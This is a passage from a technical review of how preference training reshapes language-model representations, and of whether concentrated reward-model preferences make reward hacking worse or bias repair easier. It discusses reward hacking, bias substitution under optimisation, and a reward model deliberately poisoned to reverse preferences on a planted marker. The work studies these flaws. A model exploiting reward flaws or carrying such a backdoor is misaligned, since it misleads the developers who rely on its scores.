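Sinha and colleagues think DPO and ORPO interfere with existing preference information because their objectives directly optimise the difference in log-probability within pairs, whereas PPO, GRPO and SimPO use such differences to improve the model step by step. But if this explanation were right, SimPO should have had the same effect as DPO, because it also trains directly on a fixed set of pairs and the team used the same dataset for both.

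The team trained crosscoders to see how the features changed. A crosscoder is a pair of sparse autoencoders with a shared list of features, so each feature has one direction in the original model and another in the tuned one. If the two directions differ, training has rotated the feature, and if the second is shorter, training has weakened it. Most features persisted under every method, but DPO rotated more of them, and ORPO weakened many. The paper concludes that DPO moved preference information into directions at right angles to the original ones.

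That conclusion goes beyond the data, because the crosscoders take as input the hidden state at the final token of the prompt. This token comes before either response, so the hidden state is the same for the chosen and the rejected one. Its features may represent what kind of answer the prompt calls for, but they cannot distinguish between two answers to it. A crosscoder trained on the hidden state at the last token of each response would test the claim properly.

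A separate analysis tracked one sparse autoencoder feature in each model, but it has its own problems. The paper gives the autoencoders' size as 4,096 features, but the three it tracks are numbered 6,910, 10,154 and 15,132. It also reports that ORPO reduced the median activation of the Qwen feature by 400%, which is impossible for an activation that can't go below zero. The probe results are thus the most useful part of the study. The team also cautions that it did not intervene on any of these features, so the results don't show which of them the models use.

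### Effective rank from pretraining to reinforcement learning

Unlike these studies, Li and colleagues track the spectrum of the hidden states over the course of training. They measure its effective rank and decay exponent, computed from the last token of 15,000 passages of web text. During pretraining of OLMo-2 and Pythia models, the effective rank collapsed while the learning rate was still rising, then expanded to two or three times its size, and later contracted again, although the training loss fell almost continuously.

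During the expansion, the Pythia models' predictions came to match the frequencies of short word sequences in the training data. During the later contraction, this match levelled off, and accuracy on questions that depend on longer passages rose sharply. The team reproduced the three phases in a small model with a linear feature layer and a softmax output. The model first separates the common tokens. Its representations then expand as its predictions of those tokens become more confident, and finally it fits the rare tokens by reusing directions that are already dominant. The three phases appear only if some tokens are much more common than others and the hidden state has fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens. If either condition is missing, the effective rank only grows and then levels off. The spectrum of an untuned model therefore depends on when its developer stopped pretraining,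 and two base models may differ for this reason alone.

For later training, they followed Tülu 3.1 8B, which went through SFT, then DPO, and finally reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, instead of from a model of human preferences. The effective rank rose during SFT and DPO, then fell during RLVR. They connect the rise during DPO to its loss, which has the same form as a contrastive loss with one negative example. Earlier research on image models found that contrastive training also raises the effective rank, as the network learns new directions that separate positive from negative examples.

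The fall during RLVR coincided with less varied answers. After 2,400 steps, the model was more likely than before to solve a competition mathematics problem at least once in 16 attempts, but less likely to do so in 256 attempts. It had apparently become better at solutions it already produced often and stopped producing some of the unusual ones.

These results come from one training pipeline whose stages used different data, so the data or the order of the stages may have mattered as much as the objectives. Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational. The passages were also ordinary web text, not pairs of responses, and a model could expand its representation of language in general while the difference between good and bad responses collapsed onto one line.

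The effective rank can also rise while other measures of dimensionality fall. Suppose one direction has half the variance and 400 others split the rest equally. The effective rank is 40 and the participation ratio is 4.0. If training raises the leading direction's share to 60% and spreads the rest equally over 4,000 others, the effective rank rises to 54 and the participation ratio falls to 2.8. A higher effective rank after DPO is therefore weak evidence that the leading directions became less dominant.

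### Where the weight updates point

Training on preferences may concentrate a model's weight changes in a few directions even if its hidden states keep many dimensions. In *The Geometry of Learning*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) measured the direction of weight changes in 14 comparisons of seven base models with versions tuned using SFT, DPO or ORPO.

Their analysis starts from how gradient descent changes a weight matrix. For each token, the gradient is δaᵀ, where a is the vector of activations the matrix receives and δ measures how the loss responds to a change in the matrix's output. If a = (10, 1), then 99% of the squared gradient falls on the first input direction, whatever δ is. The objective affects only δ, because a depends only on the model and the text. So under any objective, matrices that take the hidden state as input should change mostly along directions in which the hidden states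 already vary a lot.

To test this, the team took the 50 directions of greatest variance in a layer's input and computed the share of a weight change that falls within them, divided by the share expected for a random change. This ratio averaged 2.08 for the query and key matrices, which determine which earlier tokens the model attends to, and 1.28 for the matrices that write back into the hidden state. Changes to the write matrices were also close to random, at 1.10, when measured against the 50 directions that most strongly affect the model's word predictions.

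A ratio of 2.08 is clearly above chance, but the 50 leading directions still account for only a small part of the change. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, 50 random directions would account for 1.2% of a random change, so the leading 50 account for about 2.5%.

The pattern also appears without preference training. The team trained three copies of Pythia-410M for 128 steps each, one on ordinary text, one with SFT and one with DPO. The ratios for the query and key matrices were 6.9, 3.5 and 3.7, respectively. Late pretraining of the same model, which used no preference data, gave 3.3. The first ratio is probably inflated, because the ordinary text came from the same source as the passages used to find the leading directions. The DPO copy also learned little, preferring the chosen response more strongly than its starting point did in only 46–55% of pairs. The results are still evidence that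 the enrichment does not require an alignment objective.

The optimiser partly determines the shape of an update. In the SFT and DPO copies, the raw gradients had a ratio of 7.6, but the Adam optimiser's steps had a ratio of only 3.1. Adam rescales each weight's gradient by its recent size, which reduces the dominance of the strongest directions. Studies that use the same preferences with different optimisers could therefore find different amounts of concentration in the weight changes.

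The general pattern has exceptions. In OLMo-2-7B, the change from the SFT version to the DPO version had a ratio of 2.67, while the whole change from the base model to the DPO version had a ratio of 1.70. The change during the DPO stage was much more aligned with the leading directions than the whole change was. In the Tülu pipeline, the corresponding ratios were similar, at 2.08 and 2.18.

Ruscio and Thompson also show that a model can change in places other than where it usually does. They restricted SFT to one group of matrices at a time, with the same number of trainable parameters. Training only the query and key matrices achieved 83% of the improvement from training all the groups, and training only the write matrices achieved almost all of it. But these are all measurements of weights, and a small change in weights can greatly alter the hidden states for particular responses. The study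 is evidence against a special set of directions that alignment training modifies, but it does not show how many directions separate preferred from rejected responses after training.

### Which generalisations survive

It is not well established that training on preferences generally narrows a model's representations. DPO widened the angle between responses in two models and coincided with a rising effective rank in a third. In the reward models, the angle shrank, but the difference vectors also became less aligned with the head, and nobody has counted the directions those vectors occupy. The evidence that such training generally expands representations comes from one pipeline and from web text.

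There is better evidence that the effect depends on the training objective. Puri and Prakash trained a reward model and used DPO on the same 1,000 pairs, and the angle changed in opposite directions, so the data alone cannot explain the result. The starting points and the losses both differed, so the cause could be the scalar head, the penalty on large rewards or the earlier reward training. The six-method comparison is weaker evidence that the objective matters.

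The effect of training also depends on the starting model. DPO on the same pairs widened the angle by more than 30° in Llama and by less than 8° in Qwen, which fits the earlier evidence that reward models inherit biases from the language models they are built on.

Concentration across contexts remains almost unexamined. None of these studies reports the participation ratio of the contexts' average difference vectors before and after training. Puri and Prakash's test pairs would suit this comparison because they cover eight domains, and the original and retrained models can process the same text. But with about 100 pairs per domain, the calculation would need the split-half correction or many more pairs.

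## Whether concentration makes a reward model easier to exploit or easier to repair

If a reward model scores accuracy, courtesy and clarity along one shared direction, an unwanted feature that lies along that direction could distort its scores in every domain. But a developer might also be able to find the direction and remove the flaw everywhere at once. Both can be true of the same model, because the distortion depends on how the model represents preferences and the repair depends on how it represents the flaw.

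### The argument for risk

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Several attributes that people value share a direction, and the scalar head rewards movement along it.
2. An unwanted feature, such as length, also has a component along this direction.
3. Optimisation increases whatever raises the score.
4. The unwanted feature therefore increases in every domain where developers use the reward model.

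The high cosines that Nadaf found between attributes in Skywork support the first premise. For the second, he found that a verbosity direction had a cosine of 0.32 with the head, slightly higher than the 0.29 for helpfulness. However, his directions for confidence and hedging, which should be opposites, both had positive cosines with the head (0.26 and 0.25). His concept directions may therefore share a component that has little to do with the concepts they are named after. In a separate test, Skywork tended to score longer responses lower, although the test had only three pairs.

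A simple example shows how the third premise works. Suppose that

score = 0.8 × quality + 0.6 × verbosity,

where quality and verbosity are independent and each has a standard normal distribution across responses. The score then also has a standard normal distribution, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. It agrees with quality on 80% of random pairs, which would look respectable on a benchmark. A developer now generates many responses and keeps those that score 3, a level that only about one response in 740 reaches. Their expected quality is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 and their expected verbosity is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. If the score had measured quality alone, the same selection would have given a quality of 3 and average verbosity.

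Selection still improved quality considerably, so the harm depends on how much people dislike verbosity. Suppose the true value of a response is its quality minus half the square of its verbosity, so that padding and terseness are both bad. True value then averages −0.5 across unselected responses. Expected true value peaks at 0.57 for responses that score 2.2, falls to 0.46 at a score of 3, and reaches −0.82 at a score of 5. Strong enough selection therefore produces worse responses than no selection.

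For selection to change verbosity, the reward model's head must have a component along verbosity, but preferences don't have to occupy few dimensions. If all preferences lay on one line at right angles to verbosity, the participation ratio would be 1 and selection would leave verbosity unchanged.

Spreading preferences out doesn't prevent the problem either. In the earlier example of four contexts with directions at right angles, the head was (½, ½, ½, ½). Suppose verbosity lies along the first context's direction. The reward model uses the same head for every prompt, so verbosity has a weight of ½ in all four contexts, provided the model represents it the same way in each. The argument's conclusion therefore follows largely from having a single head. Puri and Prakash saw a flaw spread this way when training on harmful medical advice reversed preferences in other domains, but they didn't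 count the directions involved.

Concentration affects the size and number of the flaws. If all four contexts shared verbosity's direction, the head would be (1, 0, 0, 0), and verbosity would have a weight of 1 instead of ½. Unwanted features along the other three axes would have no weight, while the spread-out head gives each of them ½. The squared weights on perpendicular axes always add up to the squared length of the head, which is 1 in both cases. A concentrated model could therefore have one severe flaw instead of several milder ones.

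### The argument for repair

If a flaw lies along a known direction v of length 1, a developer can replace the head w with w − (w·v)v, which gives no weight to v. Removing the component along v from the head's input hidden states has the same effect on the reward. Neither edit requires further training. In the example, removing verbosity leaves a score that measures only quality.

The result depends on estimating v accurately. Suppose the developer estimates the verbosity direction from pairs in which the longer response is usually the better one. In (quality, verbosity) coordinates, the estimate might be (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). Removing it from the head leaves (0.224, −0.168), which ranks responses in the same order as (0.8, −0.6). The table compares the heads after rescaling each to length 1.

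| Head | Weights on quality and verbosity | Quality at a score of 3 | Verbosity at a score of 3 | Agreement with quality on random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 and 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 80% |
| After removing the true direction | 1 and 0 | 3.0 | 0 | 100% |
| After removing the inaccurate estimate | 0.8 and −0.6 | 2.4 | −1.8 | 80% |

The inaccurate edit turns a preference for padding into an equally strong preference for terseness, and accuracy on random pairs doesn't reveal the change. If quality and verbosity lay on the same line, the edit would remove the reward entirely. A repair can therefore work only if the flaw occupies few directions and those directions are separate from the ones the model needs to judge quality. Concentration of preferences can make repair harder, because removing the shared direction leaves the model with less information for ranking responses.

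### Removing one direction for each bias

*One Bias After Another* tested this kind of repair on five reward models. For each bias, the team averaged the hidden states of responses with the feature and of responses without it, then removed the direction of the difference between the two averages. The length direction came from concise and verbose correct answers to school mathematics problems, which averaged 171 and 477 words. The table shows how often each model preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one before and after the removal.

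| Reward model | Concise correct answer, before → after | Verbose correct answer, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| Allen AI Llama 8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

DeBERTa's accuracy on verbose answers fell to about chance without the length direction, so its success with them came entirely from their length. The four newer models were biased towards shorter answers and sometimes preferred a shorter wrong answer to a longer correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to prevent a preference for length, and may have overcorrected.

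Removing a direction for hedging also worked well. Before the change, adding an expression of uncertainty to a correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. Afterwards, it changed each model's accuracy by between −1.8 and +3.6 points. Results for answer position were mixed. DeBERTa's bias towards the last option shrank greatly, but the multiple-choice results of two Skywork models hardly changed.

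Removing the length direction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%, and no model lost more than 2.2 points. An average loss of nearly five points would still have passed the paper's formal test, so the measured differences are more reassuring than the test result.

In one of the Skywork models, removing the hedging direction cut the average reward gap between chosen and rejected responses from 20.2 to 5.2, but the removal changed no Skywork model's accuracy by more than 0.6 points. About three quarters of that model's average gap lay along a direction estimated only from whether answers expressed uncertainty, which supports the premise that unwanted and valued features can share a direction. The result also shows that a direction can account for most of the average gap without being necessary for ranking responses, although a few pairs with very large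 gaps may account for much of that average.

The team also had each reward model choose the best of 64 responses to a prompt, which is closer to how developers use these models. Removing the length direction raised average accuracy on mathematics problems from 62.1% to 62.8%. The whole gain came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%, and no other model changed by more than 0.2 points. On open-ended prompts from AlpacaEval, the edit improved the length-adjusted win rate of four models and worsened that of the Allen AI model.

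### Biases that resist removal

The same method failed for agreement with the user. On the BigBench questions, removing an agreement direction from Skywork Qwen 8B reduced the rate at which it followed a user's wrong suggestion from 36.5% to 16.0%. But when the model had initially been wrong and the user suggested the right answer, it also reduced the rate at which the suggestion helped, from 57.0% to 16.8%. Linear classifiers were poor at distinguishing agreement with correct users from agreement with incorrect ones, with AUCs between 0.49 and 0.77. Concentration seems to make repair harder here, because useful and harmful agreement share a direction.

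The reward models also favoured responses that resembled the writing of particular language models. The correlations were weak, averaging about 0.1, but reached 0.37 for one combination of reward model and language model. The paper classifies this style bias and agreement as too complex for a linear correction, but doesn't establish that they are nonlinear. Removing one direction reduced the AUC for style from 0.66–0.85 to 0.53–0.62. The AUC for answer position, which the paper classifies as simple, fell similarly, from 0.64–0.94 to 0.51–0.54. For any label with two values, a near-chance result after removing one direction is weak evidence that a bias is concentrated.

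### Editing the head along several directions

In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) removed directions for several flaws at once. They built a benchmark of 1,203 matched pairs, each with a good response and a flawed one. For 784 pairs about law, policy and compliance, a language model rewrote a good answer to introduce one flaw, such as unsupported authority or missing caveats, while keeping the length nearly the same. The other 419 pairs come from an existing benchmark and cover more general flaws, such as answering a different question. Eight public reward models each scored the good response higher in 68–84% of the test pairs.

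The team selected the three or four kinds of flaw on which each model did worst in the training data. For each kind, they averaged the differences between the hidden states of the flawed and good responses, using only the training pairs the model had ranked incorrectly. This gave one direction per kind of flaw. They then subtracted from the head α times its component in the span of these directions. They used 157 pairs for training, 79 for choosing α and 967 for testing.

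The paper reports that accuracy on the selected flaws rose by an average of 21.1 percentage points, and was 13.7 points higher than with the better of two fine-tuning methods. Averaging the results in its main table gives larger differences, of 24.0 and 16.6 points. The fine-tuned models are a fairly weak comparison because they kept the original head and trained on at most 942 pairs.

The edits behind these gains reversed the directions' effect on the reward rather than just removing it. Setting α = 1 would remove the effect, but the chosen values ranged from 1.10 to 2.50, so every edited head penalised what the original had rewarded. In RM-Mistral, where α was 2.50, the new penalty was 1.5 times as strong as the old reward. The experiment shows that a few directions can be very useful for correcting a reward, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement would remain with α = 1.

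The paper's table also shows small declines, of up to 1.9 points, on the other kinds of flaw in three of the eight models, although according to the text all eight improved. GRM-Llama-3.2 fell from 36.2% to 28.9% on the mathematics part of RM-Bench, although its overall score rose. Most other models improved on RM-Bench too, but the team considered RM-Bench results when choosing α, so the benchmark wasn't a fully independent test.

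Liu and colleagues conclude that reward hacking occupies a multidimensional space. But they computed one direction for each of the three or four kinds of flaw they chose, so they would get several dimensions almost regardless of how the model represents the flaws. They also averaged only about nine pairs to get each direction, and with so few pairs, sampling noise can make identical directions look nearly perpendicular.

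Their other evidence comes from splitting each direction into a part related to general style and a remainder. Removing the style part lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, removing the remainder raised it by 5.3, and removing the full directions raised it by 16.7. The team takes this as evidence that the directions interact, but a threshold could produce the same pattern. Suppose a flawed response leads by 1 point of reward, and removing either part reduces its lead by 0.6. The flawed response stays ahead by 0.4 if one part is removed, but falls behind by 0.2 if both are. Accuracy then improves only when both parts are removed, even though their effects on the reward just add up.

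### Locating a flaw does not explain its cause

Editing the head has a predictable effect on a response's score, because the reward is linear at that point. The effect of changing an earlier component is much harder to predict. Nadaf found that a component's contribution along w did not predict how much the reward changed when he swapped its activations.

There is little evidence for this. Each model's average correlation between the two measures comes from only three response pairs, one each for helpfulness, correctness and safety. The full set of about 695 pairs was used for other measurements. The individual correlations ranged from −0.45 to 0.13. Swapping an early component also changes the input to everything after it, so large effects from early swaps are not surprising.

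This objection doesn't rule out editing the head, because that repair doesn't require knowing which component produced the flaw. It matters more for repairs inside the network and for claims that attributes share a mechanism. For example, Nadaf compared the ten components that contributed most to the reward for different attributes. Their overlap, measured as shared components divided by all components on either list, was 0.82–1.00 in Skywork and 0.43–0.67 in ArmoRM. Skywork appears to use nearly the same components for every attribute, but the overlap can't show that the attributes depend on the same computation, because these contributions don't predict causal effects.

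### Removing one bias can strengthen another

An edit that works on existing responses may fail once a policy starts optimising against the new reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, argue that correcting a single bias can shift optimisation pressure to other unwanted features. Adding overconfidence to the earlier example shows how. Suppose that

score = (2 × quality + 2 × verbosity + overconfidence) / 3,

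with all three features independent and standard normal. Responses that score 3 have an expected quality of 2, a verbosity of 2 and an overconfidence of 1. If the developer removes verbosity from the score and selects equally rare responses, the expected values become 2.7, 0 and 1.3. Quality has improved, but so has overconfidence, because the same amount of selection now acts on fewer features. Whether the repair helps overall depends on how harmful overconfidence is.

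Lamparth and colleagues demonstrated a harmful case by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a Skywork reward model with GRPO. They subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token in a response. They tested three penalty strengths, including zero, with four training runs each. The penalty shortened responses as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels in the runs without the penalty, so the penalty caused the shift.

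However, unlike removing a length direction, a length penalty actively rewards short answers, which leave less room for caveats and reasoning. Some of the overconfidence and lost accuracy may therefore be a direct effect of brevity, and the experiment doesn't show that removing the direction would have the same result.

The paper also proves that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can reliably distinguish a successful repair from substitution or overcorrection, even if researchers know the true reward of every response in the set. This is because the outcome depends on what the policy writes after training. For example, if the set contains no responses that are both very short and very confident, researchers can't use it to measure how much the edited model rewards them. The team surveyed 30 published repair methods and found none with enough reported evidence to rule out these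 failures.

*One Bias After Another* reports that an earlier method for correcting length bias reduced the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across responses to many prompts. But among the 64 responses to a single prompt, the average size of the correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.12. Choosing the best response to a prompt depends only on comparisons between responses to that prompt, so the correction would not have helped with that choice, despite the lower correlation across prompts.

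Concentration could make substitution less likely, because substitution requires the head to reward a second unwanted feature that lies at least partly outside the removed direction. If verbosity and overconfidence shared a direction, for example, removing it would remove both. Neither paper measured whether the biases in its experiments shared directions.

### When rewording changes the preferred response

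*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) examines pairs of responses that four reward models ranked correctly until researchers paraphrased the text or added statements about how safe or harmful a response was, without changing its substance. One of the four models had also been trained on deliberately corrupted data, which made it reverse its preferences when a particular marker appeared in the prompt.

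The researchers used sparse autoencoders to look for signs of these reversals in the middle of each network. In a Skywork model, a classifier using autoencoder features distinguished paraphrased pairs that had reversed from the original pairs 94.6% of the time, compared with 50.9% for one using raw hidden states. The largest shifts affected a small subset of the features.

This is weaker evidence of concentration than it seems. Autoencoder features are sparse by design, while a shift along a single direction can change every coordinate of a raw hidden state, so counting changed coordinates doesn't show which representation uses fewer directions. The team also applied the autoencoder to each token before averaging over the response, so the autoencoder's features could retain information that the averaged hidden states lost.

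The attempted repairs are more informative. The table shows, as a range across models, the share of reversed pairs that each method restored to the correct order on a safety dataset.

| Cause of the reversal | Steering the raw hidden state | Suppressing selected features | Learned correction using all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 8–32% | 26–44% | 21–65% |
| Added statements | 2–41% | 25–61% | 81–100% |
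| Planted marker (one model) | 1% | 95% | 21% |

The test included only reversed pairs, so random scores would restore 50% of them. The results for paraphrases are therefore poor, especially since the repairs also damaged some correct rankings. In the Skywork model based on Qwen, suppressing the features associated with paraphrases lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 83.0% to 59.6%.

Suppressing a fixed set of features worked best on the planted flaw, which depends on a single marker. The paper suggests that paraphrases are harder to correct because their effects are more diffuse. This fits the argument that concentrated flaws are easier to repair, but the planted flaw was also the most artificial one. The researchers didn't measure how many directions each flaw occupied, so something else about the flaws could explain the difference.

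### Comparing more and less concentrated models

To show that concentration itself makes a reward model easier to exploit, a study would have to compare models that differ in concentration. Nadaf's two models, ArmoRM and Skywork, come closest to allowing this comparison, but the cosines between his four attribute directions don't establish which model is more concentrated. In ArmoRM the cosines were 0.34–0.95, which allows a participation ratio anywhere from 1.1 to 3.0, and that range contains the entire range possible for Skywork.

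His tests for biases are even less conclusive. Skywork penalised confident and heavily formatted responses, while ArmoRM rewarded both, but each result comes from only two pairs. The models also differ in training data and kind of head. The eight models in *HARVE* and the five in *One Bias After Another* would support a better comparison, because both teams measured flaws on hundreds of examples. But neither paper reports how concentrated the models' preferences are across contexts.

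## Measuring first and intervening second

A finished reward model's participation ratio doesn't show how much of its concentration came from its base model. Suppose reward training lowers the ratio of the context averages from 2.1 to 2.0 in a model built on Llama and from 4.5 to 3.0 in one built on Gemma. Training barely changed the Llama model and removed a third of the Gemma model's effective dimensions, yet the finished Llama model is more concentrated.

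A baseline shows that something changed during training, but finding the cause also requires a control, such as the politeness run in the study by Puri and Prakash. In their Llama reward model, every run shrank the spread of rewards by a factor of three to six in every category of RewardBench 2. The runs on harmful advice shrank the spread substantially more than the control only in the safety category, by factors of 1.36 and 1.51.

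A researcher could compute the baseline after seeing the results, since the base model's weights remain available, but computing it first forces them to choose a metric before knowing which result is convenient. With 32 layers, two token positions, four summary measures and the option of centring, there are 512 possible values for each model, and a researcher could probably find some that support almost any conclusion.

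### Three predictions

The earlier arguments about risk and generalisation lead to three predictions about reward models trained on the same data:

| A lower baseline participation ratio predicts | How to measure it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Better accuracy on new domains | Loss of accuracy on contexts absent from training | Models with low ratios lose as much accuracy as the others, or more |
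| More sensitivity to length and style | Change in reward when a response gets longer or gains headings but keeps its content | Sensitivity stays the same or falls as the ratio falls |
| A larger decline under optimisation | Fall in true quality from its peak as selection becomes stronger | Models with low ratios decline as little as the others, or less |

All three could be true, since a shared direction can carry both useful information and a flaw to new domains. The second and third are less certain because a single head can spread a flaw to every context even when preferences are not concentrated.

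Each prediction applies after accounting for the quality of the base model and the diversity of the data, because a better language model might have a lower ratio and also generalise better for unrelated reasons. The researcher should decide in advance what size of effect is negligible, for example a difference of two percentage points in accuracy when the ratio doubles. The prediction has failed if the 95% confidence interval for the effect lies entirely below that threshold, but a non-significant result alone doesn't refute it.

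### A study of ten models

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) provide much of a suitable design in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*. They trained reward models from six base models, three from the Llama 3 family and three from Qwen2.5, on 51,200 comparisons. Their four test sets cover each combination of training or new prompts with responses from the 17 language models that generated the training responses or from four new models. This lets researchers measure failure on new prompts separately from failure on new writing styles.

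Adding Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B, OLMo 2 7B and Mistral 7B would give ten base models from five families. Hong and colleagues chose new response writers from outside their reward models' families, but three of the four are Gemma, OLMo and Mistral models, so the larger study would need different writers.

The rest of the plan could be as follows:

- **Contexts:** ten domains, such as mathematics, coding, personal advice and fiction, with eight for training and two for testing. Each has 5,000 comparisons for training and another 5,000 for measuring concentration, with human verdicts and no shared prompts.
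- **Main measure:** the uncentred participation ratio of the context averages, with the split-half correction, in the final layer and averaged over the tokens of each response. A layer two thirds of the way through the network is a secondary measure.
- **Training:** four random seeds per base model, with the same data and settings, plus a control run with arbitrary labels.
- **Outcomes:** the three in the table above, each with a threshold that the researcher publishes before training.

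With 5,000 comparisons per context instead of 100, the standard deviation of the dot product in the earlier split-half example falls from 1.3 to about 0.04.

For the third outcome, the researcher can have each reward model select the best of n responses, then score the selected responses with a stronger "gold" reward model as a proxy for human judgement. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) did this with up to 405 responses per prompt in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*. Hong and colleagues used ArmoRM as their gold model. A gold model can also be biased, so human raters should compare a sample of the selected responses too.

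The main limitation is the number of models. A correlation r across n models differs from zero at the 5% level if

|r|√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

exceeds the critical value of the t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. For ten models, that value is 2.31, so r has to be above about 0.63 or below −0.63. The table shows how this limit changes with the number of models, and how often a study would detect a true correlation of 0.5.

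| Models | Smallest significant correlation | Chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.81 | 18% |
| 10 | 0.63 | 33% |
| 20 | 0.44 | 64% |
| 30 | 0.36 | 82% |

Adjusting for base-model quality raises the limit for ten models to 0.67, and adjusting for model size as well raises it to 0.71. Noise in the concentration measure makes detection even harder. If 60% of the variation in measured concentration between models is real, a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as only 0.62. Models from the same family resemble one another, so ten models that include several from one family provide less evidence than ten independent ones. Running more seeds makes each model's outcome more precise but doesn't increase the number of models.

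A study of this size is also poorly suited to refuting the predictions. If the observed correlation were zero, its 95% confidence interval would run from −0.63 to 0.63. The ten-model comparison is therefore most useful for finding very strong relationships and estimating how much the measurements vary.

### Varying the data within one model

A stronger test changes the preference data while keeping the base model fixed. For example, every run could train Llama 3.2 3B on 5,000 comparisons, all from one context in the narrow condition and 625 from each of eight contexts in the broad condition. Each narrow run draws its context at random, so that the narrow condition isn't always mathematics. Response writers, response lengths and annotator agreement should match across conditions.

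Baseline concentration can differ between conditions even when the base model is the same, because the difference vectors depend on the comparisons. A researcher can therefore measure concentration on each training set before training, then use one fixed set of comparisons to see how training changed the model. If accuracy on new domains has a standard deviation of two percentage points between runs, a researcher comparing ten narrow runs with ten broad runs would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 2.7 points.

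Random assignment shows the effect of data diversity, but diversity changes more than concentration because a broad dataset also exposes the model to more kinds of text. *Coverage-aware Semantic Representation Learning for Underrepresented Visual Concepts* (2026) describes a more selective intervention on bird photographs. Before comparing any models, the researchers chose 24 combinations of a species and a visual attribute. They reduced the training evidence for each combination while keeping other examples of both the species and the attribute. They tested a linear probe on unchanged images.

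A preference study could copy this by removing only the comparisons in which the correct answer is the less polite one. The remaining data would still cover correctness and politeness in every context, but would no longer separate the two. If concentration rises and accuracy falls on test pairs where correctness and politeness conflict, the range of topics can't explain these changes. The test still wouldn't prove that concentration caused the fall in accuracy, since both changes could result from the missing comparisons. Changing concentration by a different method, while keeping the data fixed, would help show whether it did.

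The data should also come from more than one source. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) studies models trained to have an unusual trait so that researchers can test whether interpretability tools find it. Regenerating the training data by a different procedure made the trait consistently harder to find and changed which training methods produced the most interpretable models. Repeating the diversity experiment with responses from a second procedure would show whether its result also depends on how the responses were generated.

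### Preserving the base model's features

Several existing training methods could change concentration, although their developers designed them for other purposes. Yang, Ding and colleagues proposed the Generalizable Reward Model (GRM) because a new scalar head starts with random weights, which can distort useful features early in training. GRM keeps the original word-predicting output next to the scalar head and trains both:

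loss = (1 − α) × reward loss + α × text-generation loss.

The simplest version of the second term rewards the model for giving high probability to the chosen responses, so the hidden states must remain useful for writing text as well as for scoring it. The table shows accuracy for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model after training on 400,000 comparisons. For the frozen model, training updates only a small neural network on top of fixed features.

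| Method | Same source as training data | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 63.8% | 66.4% | 69.5% |
| Ordinary reward model | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| GRM | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |

Ordinary training raised accuracy over the frozen model by 8.3 points on data from the same source as the training data, but by only 1.7 points on MT-Bench. Most of the accuracy on MT-Bench was therefore already available from the base model's features. GRM's advantage over ordinary training on HHH-Alignment grew from 6.4 to 8.4 points when training used only 40,000 comparisons. In the best-of-n experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, the gold score rose to 1.5 with GRM and to 0.5 with the ordinary reward model.

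GRM should keep concentration close to its baseline, but the team didn't measure this. The text-generation loss could also help by teaching the model more about the chosen responses. If ordinary reward training leaves the participation ratio unchanged, preserving the original concentration can't explain GRM's gains.

### Keeping the average reward near zero

Hong and colleagues attribute overfitting in reward models to hidden states whose lengths vary too much. The scalar head's length stayed near 1 during training, while the difference vectors grew longer and a minority became very long. Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation (BSR), adds a penalty for each batch of training pairs:

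penalty = λ × (average of all rewards in the batch)².

With Llama 3.1 8B, BSR improved accuracy on RM-Bench by more than 5%. Reinforcement learning with the resulting reward model produced responses that were 40% shorter and raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 7%.

The penalty does not directly limit how far apart rewards are. If one pair in a batch scores 30 and −10 and the other scores −5 and −15, the average reward is zero and the batch incurs no penalty. The penalty also pushes the chosen and rejected hidden states by the same amount along the head, so its direct effect cancels in the difference vector.

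BSR's effect on concentration should therefore be indirect. If BSR shortens the few longest difference vectors, the variance will probably become less concentrated, because those vectors will no longer dominate the second-moment matrix. But there is no clear reason for the contexts' average directions to become more or less alike. A developer should compare the lengths of the difference vectors before and after ordinary training, since BSR has little to correct if training doesn't produce a long tail of lengths.

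### Information bottlenecks

An information bottleneck is designed to make the reward depend on less of the hidden state. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, use a variational bottleneck, which replaces the hidden state with a random vector z. A network computes the mean and variance of each entry of z from the hidden state, and the reward depends only on z. In its standard form, the loss is

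preference loss + β × KL(distribution of z ‖ standard normal distribution).

An entry with mean 0 and variance 1 for every response carries no information and adds no penalty. Training keeps information only if it lowers the preference loss by more than the penalty it adds, so raising β should increase concentration. However, the bottleneck may discard weak signals, including preferences that rarely matter in the training data. It can also keep a shortcut that predicts the labels, because doing so lowers the loss too.

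In *Compression at a Cost*, Liu and Shukla examined what a bottleneck removes. They trained reward models on safety data with different values of β and fitted sparse autoencoders to the representations immediately before and after the bottleneck. Features for spurious structures disappeared completely, but features relevant to safety also became weaker. An ordinary reward model averaged a higher score on RewardBench than the best model with a bottleneck.

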